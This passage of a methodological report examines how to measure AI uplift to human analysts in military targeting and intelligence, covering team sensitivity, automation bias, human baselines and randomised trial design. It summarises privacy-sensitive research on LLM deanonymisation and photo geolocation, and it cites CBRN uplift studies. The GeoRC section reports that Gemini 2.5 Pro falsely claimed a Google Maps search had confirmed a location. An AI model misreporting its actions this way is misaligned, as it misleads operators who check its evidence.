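When a model improves, the team improves by less. If the score of the model in the first row rises from 80% to 90% and the operator behaves as before, the team's score rises by only 6.5 points, from 72% to 78.5%, and complementarity falls to −11.5.

The example also assumes that the operator is right half the time after a rejection, whether or not the model was right. That is probably too high for the photographs the model got wrong, because a photograph that misleads a model often misleads people too. If the operator were right on only a quarter of those, they would correct the model on 2 photographs instead of 4. How much an operator can add therefore depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, which cannot be determined from their separate scores.

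### The best possible team

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements made on uncertain evidence, gives an upper limit on how well two judges can perform together. Suppose the judges must decide whether two accounts belong to the same person. Each pair of accounts provides some evidence of a match. True matches provide more on average, but the ranges overlap, so a judge will make some mistakes wherever they set the threshold for saying yes.

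Sensitivity, written d' and read "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate (another name for recall) and the false-alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge who guesses has a d' of 0. The measure separates skill from readiness to say yes, so an operator who flags more accounts will raise both rates but won't necessarily change d'. If matches and non-matches are equally common and the judge sets the threshold midway between them, a d' of 1.0 means about 69% of answers are correct, and a d' of 2.0 about 84%.

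The best team adds up the evidence from both judges and gives more weight to the one with the higher d'. If their errors are independent, the random parts of the evidence partly cancel, and the team's sensitivity is:

d'(team) = √(d'(operator)² + d'(model)²)

With perfect teamwork, an operator at 1.0 and a model at 2.0 could together reach √5, or 2.24, which corresponds to about 87% correct. That is about 18 percentage points better than the operator alone, but only about 3 points better than the model alone.

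Errors are rarely independent. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the formula becomes:

d'(team)² = (d'(operator)² + d'(model)² − 2ρ × d'(operator) × d'(model)) / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.5, the same pair gives (1 + 4 − 2) / 0.75 = 4, so the best team scores 2.0, the same as the model alone. The operator adds nothing because their evidence amounts to a half-strength copy of the model's with extra noise. The weaker judge is redundant whenever the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker judge's sensitivity to the stronger's, here 1.0 to 2.0.

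Two models with identical scores could offer the same operator very different gains, because the gain depends on whether the model succeeds where the operator would fail. An operator who knows the region and a model that is good at recognizing architecture may fail on different photographs, so each can correct some of the other's errors. But Sonnet 5 mistook the Cape Town pub for the famous Stags Head in New Zealand and placed it in Wellington, and an operator who would have made the same association could not have corrected it.

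### How far short people fall

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to this limit. They recruited 113 people at Flinders University in Australia and excluded five who did barely better than guessing. The rest saw images made of blue and orange dots and had to say which colour was in the majority. The split averaged 52% to 48%. In half of the scored trials, a computer aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time (a d' of 3.0) and that they were free to disagree with it.

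Participants were right about 84% of the time on their own, a d' of roughly 2.0, and about 90% of the time with the aid. The aid alone would have reached 93%, and an ideal team about 96%. Across three experiments, the aid raised participants' d' by 0.54 on average, which is the uplift. Their d' with the aid was still 1.00 below the ideal team's. It was also 0.29 below what they would have reached by following the better of themselves and the aid, which gives a complementarity of −0.29.

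The ideal team needs to know how strong the aid's evidence is as well as which answer it supports. In two of the experiments the aid showed this strength as a number, and a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the other it gave only the colour. Participants did no better with the number, and Bartlett and McCarley suspect that they ignored it. A points system with rewards and penalties made no clear difference either. The researchers tentatively favour an analysis in which people moved towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have.

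These participants had advantages that an intelligence analyst usually lacks. They knew the aid's error rate, and they learned after every image whether they had been right. An analyst using a language model may not know reliably how accurate it is on the case at hand, and may never learn whether a judgement about a location was correct. But the participants were students paid ten Australian dollars to sort dots, so they had little at stake and no information to add beyond what they saw. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found the same kind of shortfall in a task closer to imagery analysis, so the result is not limited to coloured dots.

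The gap between actual and ideal teams also changes with the quality of the aid. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) found that people came close to the ideal when the aid was hardly better than chance and fell far below it when the aid was reliable. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders, points out that the best response to a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who are reluctant to take advice get it right by default. The same thesis found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability raised sensitivity compared with one at 60%. Better aids therefore help more, but more of their potential goes unused. An evaluator who assumes that a fixed fraction of the model's advantage reaches the operator will misjudge the operator's gain as models improve.

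### When the model is the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar result in their meta-analysis, which covers a much wider range of tasks. The average complementarity was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Their 2026 update for generative AI also found a loss on average. The more useful result for targeting is that combining people with AI produced gains where the people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

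The accept-or-reject example suggests one reason. An operator who is better than the model is likely to be good at recognising its mistakes, and can replace a rejected answer with a good one. An operator who is worse than the model has to judge answers they could not have produced, and each wrong rejection replaces a good answer with a poor one. If this explanation holds, a team that outperforms both the operator and the model working alone can fall behind the model as the model improves, even while the operator's uplift keeps growing.

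### Over-trust and distrust in military decisions

Operators can perform worse than the model if they trust it too little, or worse than they would alone if they trust it too much. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, may lead an operator to act on wrong advice or to miss something because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the system is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

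Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that much legal and ethical work on military AI assumes automation bias is the main danger. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested that assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), using a close replica of a decision-support system that a military has used in targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

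Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

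The study compares two sources of advice, so it measures neither uplift nor accuracy. A lower approval rate could be an improvement or a loss, depending on whether participants turned down mistaken strikes or sound ones. The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. Detail may help people tell good recommendations from bad, or it may make both more persuasive. Personnel in an experiment also know that nobody will die, and they may behave differently in a war.

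*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) seems to report the opposite. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

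How often people changed their answer on an algorithm's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people at the bottom of an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, peaked at 25% partway up, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know most.

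Participants may have changed their answers for good reason rather than out of bias. In the practice rounds, they classified only about 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so it was reasonable for them to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. But the descriptions did not indicate how accurate the advice was. Half of the advice conditions gave the wrong identification, so if participants saw each condition equally often, both the "algorithm" and the "analyst" were right only about half the time. The experiment shows what makes people change their minds, but it cannot measure how much they would gain from a model that is usually right.

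Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the earlier sample aged 25 or under. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected right advice in about the same share of all trials, 44.4% and 45.1%. When the advice was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

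The rejection figures may overstate aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals appear to include every trial with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of all their rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The researchers report 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and they report 1,592. If the totals do include trials in which the AI agreed, some of the supposed rejections came from people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

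The difference in how the two groups responded to wrong advice is better supported. The cadets were right on 77% of practice images, compared with 52% for the public group, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to be misled. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI, took the survey three years after the public group, and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

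### What could reconcile the findings

The two findings could both be true, because one person can show both tendencies. The operator in the worked example rejects 30% of right answers, which looks like aversion, and accepts 60% of wrong ones, which looks like automation bias. An experiment that records only how often people approve AI recommendations would show the aversion but not the automation bias.

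The stakes of the decisions also differed. *Black Box Warfare* asked people to approve strikes, and aversion was strongest when bystanders would suffer most. In the aircraft task, people only had to choose a label. An analyst might readily accept a model's suggestion that two accounts belong to one person, but balk when a similar system proposes attacking that person. If so, reliance would vary between the stages of targeting, and a result from *find* would not apply to the decision to engage.

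Differences in the participants and the information they had may explain more of the gap. Israeli military personnel probably had more relevant experience than a cross-section of the public, and the West Point results suggest that a military group is less easily misled. In the aircraft task, participants saw only a verdict and a line about testing. In the Israeli experiment that supplied more detail, the preference for human sources disappeared. No one has yet varied the stakes, the training and the amount of detail in one experiment, so we cannot say which matters most.

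A model's record can also affect how carefully operators check its answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a model succeed fifty times may stop checking it. In the worked example, that would raise the share of right answers accepted and lower the share of wrong answers rejected, so both rates would change when M does. A test with today's model therefore cannot establish these rates for the next one.

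### Testing the whole system

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluations of AI for military targeting should cover the whole system: the model, its data and interface, the operators, the command structure, and the speed at which outputs become decisions. They contend that tests in controlled, static settings show little about how a model will perform when people must process thousands of outputs under pressure, and that developers rarely test for over-reliance where its consequences would be worst.

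The experiments above support much of this, since they altered people's behavior without needing to change the model. Israeli personnel responded differently to a system when the detail on the screen changed, and changing one sentence about testing raised the rate at which West Point cadets revised their answers from 4.6% to 8.5%.

Evidence on speed is weaker. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Kahn and colleagues think that early reporting about decisions in seconds was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Even if so, the model's score did not determine the outcome, because commanders chose how certain an identification had to be. Kahn and colleagues add that if standing orders require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy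 warrants, the results may be poor even when no individual operator is biased. An experiment that tests volunteers in isolation would not detect this.

Measuring only speed can also mislead. The US Defense Department says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. If the saving came from skipping checks that used to catch mistakes, the team could be working faster but less accurately.

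A test of one model with one interface, one group of analysts and one set of deadlines gives a result only for that combination, and developers replace models faster than armies can run large trials. A poor assisted score also doesn't show which part failed. Recording the operator's questions, the model's replies and how the operator used them would help distinguish a weak model from a bad question or a wrongly rejected answer.

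## Choosing and measuring the human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task a model is given. When the people work without an AI model, their performance is H in the uplift formula. A claim that a model "matches analysts" means little unless the reader knows which analysts were measured, what tools they used and how much time they had.

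### What a baseline has to specify

Most of the *STREAM (ChemBio)* criteria for human baselines apply equally to targeting. Under these criteria, developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Those without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

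Developers often leave out details of this kind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. All three developers gave several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. The comparison covers how developers report tests in general, not only human baselines.

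In targeting work, small differences in who the participants are, how long they get and how they are paid can change the score considerably. The word "analyst" is too vague, because someone trained to interpret aerial images may never have linked two social media accounts. A one-minute limit suits a game but not an investigation, and it favours a model that answers in seconds. Volunteers paid a flat fee gain nothing by double-checking a doubtful answer, whereas an analyst whose name is on the report has a reason to.

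Analysts at work can also ask a colleague. Suppose three analysts each judge correctly 65% of the time whether two accounts belong to the same person. If their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 72% of the time. A model that scores 70% is then more accurate than any of the analysts alone, but less accurate than the three voting together.

The people and the model also need to be tested on the same items. If people are scored on 50 photographs and the model on 500, a gap between their scores may come from differences between the two sets of photographs.

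### Four groups and what each can show

In another example with invented figures, the task is to identify the town where each photograph was taken, and a model working alone gets 70% right. Everyone has web search and mapping software.

| Group | Unassisted score | Model's lead (points) | Question the baseline helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 40% | +30 | Could the model give ordinary people an ability they lack? |
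| Trained analysts, each alone | 65% | +5 | Would an employer gain by giving its staff the model? |
| Elite specialists | 80% | −10 | Has the model reached the limit of human skill? |
| A working team of analysts | 85% | −15 | Could the model take over the work as an organisation does it now? |

A developer could truthfully report that this model far outperforms people or that it falls well short of them, depending on which people it was compared with. Either result would be misleading if it were used to draw a conclusion about a different group. A 30-point lead over the public does not show that the model can do what analysts do. The model may also be useful to an agency even if it loses to elite specialists, since few agencies employ any.

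A study also needs to define "the public." Someone with a grudge against a former partner may spend a week on a search that a paid online worker would drop after ten minutes. A baseline from casual participants therefore probably understates what a determined amateur can do without a model, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

The team is the hardest group to measure, because the tester has to pay several people for each answer and let them divide the work as they normally would, but it is also the closest to how intelligence organisations operate. If colleagues already catch each other's mistakes, a model that catches the same mistakes adds little.

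### Why ordinary tools belong in the baseline

Testing analysts without their tools lowers their score but not the model's. Suppose trained analysts correctly locate 45% of the photographs with no tools, 65% with web search and mapping software, and 75% with those tools plus the model. The uplift from the model is 10 points, the difference between 75% and 65%. A tester who compared 75% with 45% would report 30 points, crediting the model with 20 points that search and maps provide. If the model alone locates 70%, comparing it with analysts who have no tools would show a lead of 25 points instead of 5.

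Removing the tools from both conditions would not solve the problem, because the trial would then exaggerate the model's value to the extent that the model duplicates what the tools already do. A model that recognises a pub saves an analyst a search, but an analyst with a search engine might have found the pub anyway.

The tools that count as ordinary depend on the workplace. On a closed military network, an analyst may have a manual and image-viewing software but no internet, in which case a baseline with web search would be too high. The bias can also favour people. If they see information that the model does not, their lead may come from that rather than from skill. GeoGuessr champions and researchers labelling Reddit profiles have both had this kind of advantage.

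### Champion players in GeoRC

The GeoGuessr figures in Anthropic's photo test were a proxy, taken from different images. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true baseline in *GeoRC* by giving champion players and models scenes from the same set and asking both to explain their answers. Two of the three players belonged to the game's Champion Division, and the third, Radu Casapu, won the 2025 World Cup. All three explained their answers for 150 of the set's 500 Street View scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, which produced 800 written explanations.

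The three players named the right country for 97.3%, 96.7% and 90.0% of scenes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.4% and GPT-5 88.4%. Two players beat every model, and the third finished narrowly behind the two Gemini models. If the researchers had recruited only the third player, they could have reported that models had overtaken champions.

The comparison is inexact. The players' percentages correspond to 146, 145 and 135 correct out of 150, and the models' to whole numbers out of 500, so Talreja and colleagues probably scored the players on the shared scenes and the models on the full set. If the other 350 scenes were harder, that would explain some of the gap. The players also sometimes used a compass, which the models lacked, to work out which hemisphere they were in. Naming the country is also a coarse test.

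A language model scored the reasons by comparing each point in one explanation with the points in a player's explanation of the same scene, then combining the results into an F1 score out of 100. The players averaged only 57 when compared with one another, because experts pick out different evidence in the same picture, so models should be compared with 57 rather than 100. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models, at 44, although it named the right country for only 77.8% of scenes. The four small open-weight models scored between 22 and 29. A language model that was given the location but not the picture scored 18 by inventing plausible evidence.

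The judge's scores differed from the players' own grading by about 12 points on a typical explanation, but the errors largely cancelled out. The standard is a more serious concern, because the three players are co-authors who helped set the rules for a good explanation, and some of their clues concern the game itself, such as the look of the Street View car. A model could reason well from other evidence and still score poorly.

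The gap in reasons matters for uplift because operators often check an answer by checking the evidence for it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a roadside post as proof that a scene was in Germany when it was in Czechia. In another, it correctly named Ukraine as the country but claimed that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, although it had no access to tools. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he believes the models recognise a country first and then look for evidence to support it. An operator who trusted such evidence would feel surer of the answer without having tested it.

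Casapu thinks perhaps only a handful of players can still outperform some of the top models. If he is right, elite players will soon be of little use as a baseline for this game. How the models compare with a trained analyst using a search engine would still be unknown.

### When the human labels are the answer key

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, income and location, from the text of 520 profiles on the discussion site Reddit. GPT-4, the best of nine models, gave the expected answer on its first guess 85.5% of the time. The researchers described the models as achieving near-expert human performance, at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed of human labellers.

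No independent group of people took the test. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves and used their labels as the answer key, so the human score was 100% by construction. The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the labellers, and GPT-4 lost a point wherever it was right and they were wrong. The labellers could also use search engines on the harder cases and see which forum each comment came from, while the models could do neither. For 51 labels, a person could work out the answer only because they knew the forum's name.

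The closest thing to a human score comes from a check on the labels, in which a second person labelled about a quarter of the data. The two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both felt reasonably sure of, or 90%. If the human baseline is 90% instead of 100%, GPT-4's score of 85.5% is 4.5 points below it instead of 14.5. But the 246 exclude labels that the second person found doubtful, so the 90% overstates human agreement. On the 222 agreed labels, GPT-4's first guess was right 92.7% of the time.

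The claimed speedup also depends on how one measures it. The human labelling took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, while GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds per profile, making it roughly 40 to 155 times faster. Staab and colleagues get a 240-fold speedup by comparing one person labelling every profile with one person running a program that processes several profiles at once. The human time also includes rating the difficulty and certainty of each label.

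More recent work has moved from inferring attributes to deanonymisation, which means naming the person behind a pseudonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tested whether an AI agent could identify the members. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. In most of the remaining cases it gave no name.

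Lermen and colleagues write that the agent does in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, but they don't report having an investigator attempt the profiles. Like Anthropic, they see the threat to privacy mainly in lower costs, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. That is plausible, but it assumes that investigators could match the agent's accuracy and would take far longer to do so. A baseline would have to record both their accuracy and their time. Investigators given several hours per profile might name more than 67% of the people, or name fewer and make fewer mistakes.

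### Four analysts in the Brazilian Air Force

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) are building an assistant that searches technical manuals and answers questions about them on computers with no internet connection. In their pilot study, four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, each with at least four years' experience, took a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, which analysts need to understand to recognise radars and similar equipment in photographs. They could consult only the relevant manual. This restriction is fair because the assistant drew on the same doctrine and analysts in this setting often have no outside resources.

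| | Correct answers out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Assistant, answers only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Assistant, with short justifications | 8 | 20.3 |

The assistant matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores, which averaged 9.5, although Dantas and colleagues write that it matches the human score. Its speed advantage also shrinks when it has to justify its answers, which the researchers consider essential for checking its work. With justifications, it took longer than the fastest analyst, who got the same score. The assistant ran on a laptop whose graphics card was too small for the model, so better hardware would probably make it faster.

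The analysts then wrote a reconnaissance report on an electronic target from an image, using their standard software and the manual. Afterwards they rated the work on scales from 1 to 7. Mental demand averaged 6.0 and effort 5.0. They were still satisfied with their own performance, rating it 2.0 on a scale where 1 means perfect.

The pilot does not measure uplift, because the analysts have not yet done either task with the assistant. It provides H and M on the quiz but no T. The average quiz score of 9.5 leaves room for a gain of only half a question, so an assisted trial could show little except a saving of time. The researchers plan to have the same analysts write a report with the assistant and rate the workload again, but they give no accuracy score for the first reports. Unless they grade both sets, the comparison will show whether the work feels easier but not whether the reports improve.

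### Why baselines are scarce, and what could be done

Palmieri and colleagues found that research on AI in open-source intelligence rarely includes evaluation by human analysts. The obstacles are practical, and each has at least a partial solution.

#### Few experts

Dantas and colleagues describe the pool of people with the courses, clearances and experience for their task as extremely limited, and those people are busy with their jobs. Retired analysts have more time, but their methods may be out of date and they may be slow with current software, so they could set the baseline too low. Journalists and police investigators who do similar work are easier to recruit, but their results apply to military analysts only so far as the tasks and training overlap.

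Using existing records costs even less because no one has to be recruited. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) draws on games in which two players independently guess where the same image was taken and are scored by distance. Records like these could supply a large baseline for ordinary players, but a researcher cannot tell how hard each player tried or control the tools and time they had.

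#### Classified methods and data

An agency that cannot show outsiders its images, sources or even manuals can run the test itself on a closed network, as the Brazilian researchers did with open-weight models, and publish only the scores. Outsiders then cannot check how hard the questions were. The agency may also have to use weaker models, because the strongest are often available only through their developers' servers. Palmieri and colleagues cite several studies that consider sending sensitive queries to an outside company an unacceptable risk.

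The alternative is an unclassified task that calls for similar skills, such as working out where ordinary photographs were taken. Anyone can inspect and repeat such a test. But someone still has to show that people who do well on it also do well on the classified work, which requires access to that work.

#### Privacy

Researchers cannot ask fifty analysts to track down fifty strangers, and often could not confirm the answers if they did. For example, Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists. They judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, but could not fully verify either figure.

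Volunteers can agree to be searched for and then confirm whether the answer is right. Bellingcat's journalists did something similar with photographs, testing models on 25 of their own holiday pictures from every continent, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. They compared the models with Google Lens, an image-search tool, rather than people, but the same pictures could be used to measure a human baseline.

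People who carefully hide their identity are the least likely to consent to being in the sample, so its cases will be easier than many real ones. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their Hacker News data, since someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile may never have cared about anonymity. For other tests, they split one person's posts into two artificial accounts and checked whether a model could match them. The correct matches are then known for certain and no one is exposed, but two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would.

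Synthetic cases involve no real people. Staab and colleagues kept the real Reddit profiles they studied private and released 525 invented examples, which other researchers could give to human participants. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on the invented examples, about 12 points lower than on the real profiles, even though it also saw the question each invented person was answering. The two sets had different mixes of easy and hard cases, so the artificial writing may not explain the whole gap. Still, an analyst's score on invented cases would not carry over directly to real ones.

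#### Models that change faster than studies

When Bellingcat repeated its photo test after two months, Google's AI Mode, which was not in the first test, ranked first. OpenAI had withdrawn the previous winner, o4-mini-high, and its newer GPT-5 did worse. A human trial that began with o4-mini-high could have ended with results for a model that was no longer available.

Human performance on a fixed set of items changes more slowly, so testers can measure it once and compare each new model with the stored result. *GeoRC* already allows this. Its newest model dates from November 2025, but Talreja and colleagues have released the players' explanations and the code for retrieving the scenes, so anyone can test a later model against the same champions.

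However, test items become less useful once they are published. Bellingcat dropped five of its 25 photographs from the second round because it had printed them in an article that a model might have had access to. Keeping the items secret prevents this but stops others from checking them. The human scores also become outdated, though more slowly. Casapu says that writing down his reasons made his practice more methodical, and analysts' scores may rise as their search engines and maps improve. A tester could retest a few people each year on part of the set to see whether the stored scores are still accurate.

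A stored baseline supplies H for as long as the items, tools and people remain comparable, and measuring M for a new model takes little time. But measuring T requires a fresh group of operators for each new model.

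## Designing a matched comparison

T can only be measured by observing people who work with the model. In a matched comparison, researchers randomly choose which operators get the model and keep everything else the same. This is a randomised controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. Comparing operators who already use a model with colleagues who don't would mix the model's effect with whatever led some of them to adopt it, such as curiosity or a heavier caseload.

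### From recruitment to analysis

The steps are easiest to follow in a completed trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks modelled on the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half the participants had ordinary internet access, and the other half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

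A trial can measure uplift only for the kind of people it recruits. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They then gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, before anyone knew who would have access to them. If they had trained only the assisted group, any gain might have come from the training rather than the model.

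An independent statistician assigned the participants at random, using a public source of random numbers that outsiders can check, and the staff could not see the list. The statistician randomized the morning and afternoon sessions separately so that each had enough workstations. A targeting trial could randomize junior and senior analysts separately so that the senior analysts do not all end up in one condition by chance.

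Both conditions need the same case files, tools and time. If every operator has 15 minutes for each photograph, the trial measures whether the model improves accuracy within that limit. If operators can stop when they like, the gain may appear as saved time instead.

Participants will always know whether they have a chatbot, but this can be hidden from the people who mark their work. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two conditions together before anyone assessed them. Written answers are harder to disguise. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, assisted novices wrote about 38 words more per answer and used step-by-step lists more often, so a marker could have guessed who had a model. A form with fixed boxes for the place, the evidence and the operator's confidence would remove many of these clues. If a model does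 the marking, it may also be biased, since *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that automated graders have favoured output from their own model family. For human markers, the standard calls for reporting how closely they agreed.

The researchers also need to decide in advance which outcome matters most, which statistical test to use and how to account for people who drop out. Hong and colleagues registered their design before the trial and their detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which condition. They lowered the standard for success on one task after the work had finished, but they could not yet tell which condition the change would favour.

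Their dropouts show why such a plan matters. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the assisted group and 55.3% of the unassisted group succeeded. The p-value was 0.059, meaning that a gap at least this large in the model's favour would appear about 6% of the time if the model made no difference. When those 25 were excluded, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% and the p-value was 0.025, below the usual 5% threshold. The first comparison is safer because access to a model may influence who drops out.

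### Separate groups, crossovers and skill levels

The simplest design puts each person in only one condition, so nothing an operator learns from the model can affect an unassisted score. But people differ greatly in skill, and with small groups this variation can hide the model's effect or be mistaken for it.

A crossover design has everyone work in both conditions, so each operator serves as their own comparison. Differences in skill largely cancel out, but the order of the conditions begins to matter. Suppose operators place 40% of photographs correctly without the model, the model adds 15 points, and practice adds 5 points in the second session. If everyone works unassisted first, scores rise from 40% to 60% and the trial reports an uplift of 20 points. The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with the model:

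| Order | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, then assisted | 40% | 60% |
| Assisted, then unassisted | 55% | 45% |

The assisted scores now average 57.5% and the unassisted scores 42.5%, which gives the correct uplift of 15 points. But this works only if practice helps both groups equally. People who begin with the model may learn from it which clues to look for, and then score 50% instead of 45% without it. The estimate then falls to 12.5 points. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, where the difference is still 15 points, but that gives up the advantage of a crossover.

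Operators also can't locate the same photograph twice, so a crossover needs two sets of cases. If one set is 10 points easier and is always used with the model, the measured uplift will be 10 points too high. Within each order, half the participants should use the first set with the model, and the other half should use the second set with it.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, combined separate groups with a partial crossover. Their 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts marked the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group planned without a model and another with one. A third group planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with one on the second. The researchers wanted to separate help with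 creating a plan from help with improving one, and in at least one field the two effects went in opposite directions. But nobody revised a plan without a model, so an improvement on the second day could have come from the model or from a second look at the plan. Adding a group that revised with ordinary tools would have separated these two causes.

To learn whether novices gain more than experts, researchers need four groups: novices with and without the model, and experts with and without it. Zhang and colleagues had only three, because their experts all worked without models. They could show that assisted novices outscored unassisted experts on some tests, but not whether experts with a model would have outscored the assisted novices.

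The complete design needs a large sample. Suppose the model raises novices from 40% to 55% and leaves experts at 70%. A trial with one case per person would need about 317 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,270 in all, to detect this 15-point difference in uplift by the method explained below. Researchers also can't assign skill at random. Experts may be older, busier or more sceptical of AI than novices, and any of these differences could explain a smaller gain.

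### How many people a trial needs

Researchers choose a sample size to limit two kinds of error. The first is finding a difference where none exists, and they usually accept a 5% chance of that. The second is missing a real difference. *Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose each operator locates one photograph, and researchers want to detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ = 40% to p₂ = 55%. The number needed in each condition is approximately:

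n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The bracket measures how much chance affects the results, and the last term is the square of the difference. This gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 people in each condition and 340 in total. Because the difference is squared, a trial to detect a difference half as large needs roughly four times as many people.

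With only 15 people in each condition, the same trial would detect the rise about 13% of the time. The success rate would have to rise from 40% to about 84% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For scores on a continuous scale, the difference would have to be about one standard deviation, which is very large for most kinds of assistance. A significant result would also overstate the gain, because the observed gap has to be about 35 points to count as significant, more than twice the real one.

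Many existing uplift trials are too small to detect moderate gains. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, mostly in biology and other civilian fields. The studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial that split 110 people evenly into two groups and gave each person one task would have about a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 55%.

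Methodologists disagree about which error to guard against. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends 95% power for studies of harmful uses, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That requires about 282 people in each condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, which requires about 288 people per condition at the usual 80% power. A trial that met both standards would need about 430 per condition.

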